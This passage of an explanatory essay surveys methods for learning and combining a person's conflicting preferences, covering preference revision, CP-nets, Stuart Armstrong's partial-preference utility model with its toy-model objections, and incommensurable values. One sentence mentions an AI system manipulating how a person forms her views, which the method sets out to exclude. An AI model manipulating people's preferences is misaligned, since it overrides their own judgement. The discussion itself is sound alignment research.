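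The two methods can still disagree about new patients. In the model fitted to one participant's answers, having one dependant instead of none mattered a great deal, a second dependant added little, and the extra years of life from a transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependants. This model should give a patient with six dependants little advantage over a patient with one, whereas a straight-line formula would keep adding to the score. But the model's accuracy for this participant was 78%, against 76% for logistic regression, which is weak evidence for either prediction. Cousins and colleagues split each person's answers at random, so the hidden questions resembled the ones they used for fitting. Questions about patients with six dependants would have been a better test.

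Modelling the steps also lets an adviser correct them. If a client ignored a feature only because she was tired, the adviser can find that step in the model, show it to her and replace it. Cousins and colleagues suggest this kind of correction. Somebody has to judge which shortcuts are mistakes, and the client's choices alone aren't enough to determine that.

### Which answer should go?

When two answers conflict, an analyst can instead keep as many answers as possible. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) adapts a method logicians use for revising beliefs. Suppose Nadia has ranked her four flats A, B, C, D, and after a second visit she says she prefers C to A. The analyst keeps the new answer and everything that doesn't conflict with it, including her ranking of D last. Her preferences for A over B and B over C can't both stay, because they would form a circle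 with the new answer.

The method then adds the old answers back, starting with the one she trusts most, and skips any that would complete a circle. If she trusts "A over B" more than "B over C", the result is C, A, B, D. If she trusts "B over C" more, it is B, C, A, D. If she trusts both equally, the method drops both and leaves B unranked against A and C. The result is always consistent, but B can end up first or third depending on which answer she trusts more, and she may never have decided that.

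Sometimes it is better to add a condition to an earlier answer than to drop it. In *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015), a diner who prefers fish to soup tastes a soup with turmeric, which she had never heard of, and now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. An analyst who deletes "fish over soup" will predict wrongly at a restaurant that has no turmeric, where she still prefers fish. The paper builds on CP-nets, which can record that the old preference holds only without turmeric.

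The analyst could also show the client the conflict and let her decide. This suits an adviser best, since the answer is then hers. But many subjects in the cancer-treatment experiment didn't know which answer to change, and a leading explanation could push a client either way. To guard against this, the analyst can explain the conflict more than once, changing the order of the arguments and the starting point. If she always settles on the same answer, he has good reason to use it. If her answer changes with the presentation, he should leave the comparison open and choose an option that does tolerably well either way.

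### Combining everything into one function

Stuart Armstrong has sketched how to build a utility function from a person's conflicting values. He starts with partial preferences, which are narrow judgements such as "I like eating bacon" or "I want to stay slim". *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* weights each judgement by how strongly the person holds it, then adds the weighted judgements into a single function.

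People also have views about their own preferences. Suppose a person's preference for bacon has a weight of 0.5 and her preference for being slim has a weight of 0.7, and eating bacon scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The total is −0.2, so she should avoid it. If she also thinks that she shouldn't worry about her weight, this might reduce the weight on being slim to 0.3, and the total becomes 0.2. However strongly she holds that view, it can't take the weight below zero, because a negative weight would mean that she wanted to be fat, not just that she didn't care about being slim.

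Armstrong proposes estimating what a person would come to think about questions she has never considered. In his example, she might oppose liposuction after hearing that lazy people use it to cheat, but accept it after hearing that efficient people use it to save effort. He would average her views across the futures in which she forms one without an AI system manipulating her. He admits that the definition of those futures is vitally important and still missing. Without it, the method can't be used to extend her preferences to liposuction.

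Filling gaps causes problems even in simple cases. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #1* gives the items in a ranked list evenly spaced scores centred on zero, so four flats score −3, −1, 1 and 3, and three houseboats score −2, 0 and 2. The best flat now scores higher than the best houseboat, although nobody has compared flats with houseboats. A commenter pointed out that adding near-copies can reverse this order. If we add two houseboats that are almost identical to the worst one but very slightly less attractive, the five houseboats score −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the best houseboat scores higher than the best flat.

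Armstrong replied that such tiny preferences belong in a separate list with a very low weight. This restores the original order, but someone now has to decide which preferences are tiny. Another commenter imagined one list of outcomes in which everyone's basic needs are met, and a separate list of outcomes in extreme poverty. Both lists would average zero, so some outcomes in poverty would score above some in comfort. Armstrong proposed adding a third preference, for comfort over poverty, which works when somebody notices that it is missing. He later marked this version of the model as obsolete. *Full toy model for preference learning* reports that working through an example suggested a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

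A deeper objection, which Armstrong makes to elegant theories, is that every method of combining preferences discards something a person cares about. For example, hedonic utilitarianism gives a complete ranking but ignores most of what people value, because it counts only pleasure and pain. Armstrong aims for an "adequate" result, which avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's present values and gives real influence to anything she cares about strongly.

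A weighted sum discards things too. Armstrong mentions people for whom a moral theory that is 99.99% total utilitarianism is much worse than one that is 100%. Giving any weight to their other values loses the purity they want. Revising as few answers as possible discards whichever judgement the person trusted least, which may be a new and better one. Models of noise and context lose any feature of the person's choices that the modeller has classed as error, such as a polite guest avoiding the largest slice of cake.

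*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to utility functions more generally, because they leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose Nadia can't say how much lower her rent would have to be to make up for living further from her father. To use a weighted sum, the agent would still have to pick a figure, which it would then apply to every later choice. It could instead keep a wide range of figures, check whether one flat does well across the whole range, and ask her again only if none does.
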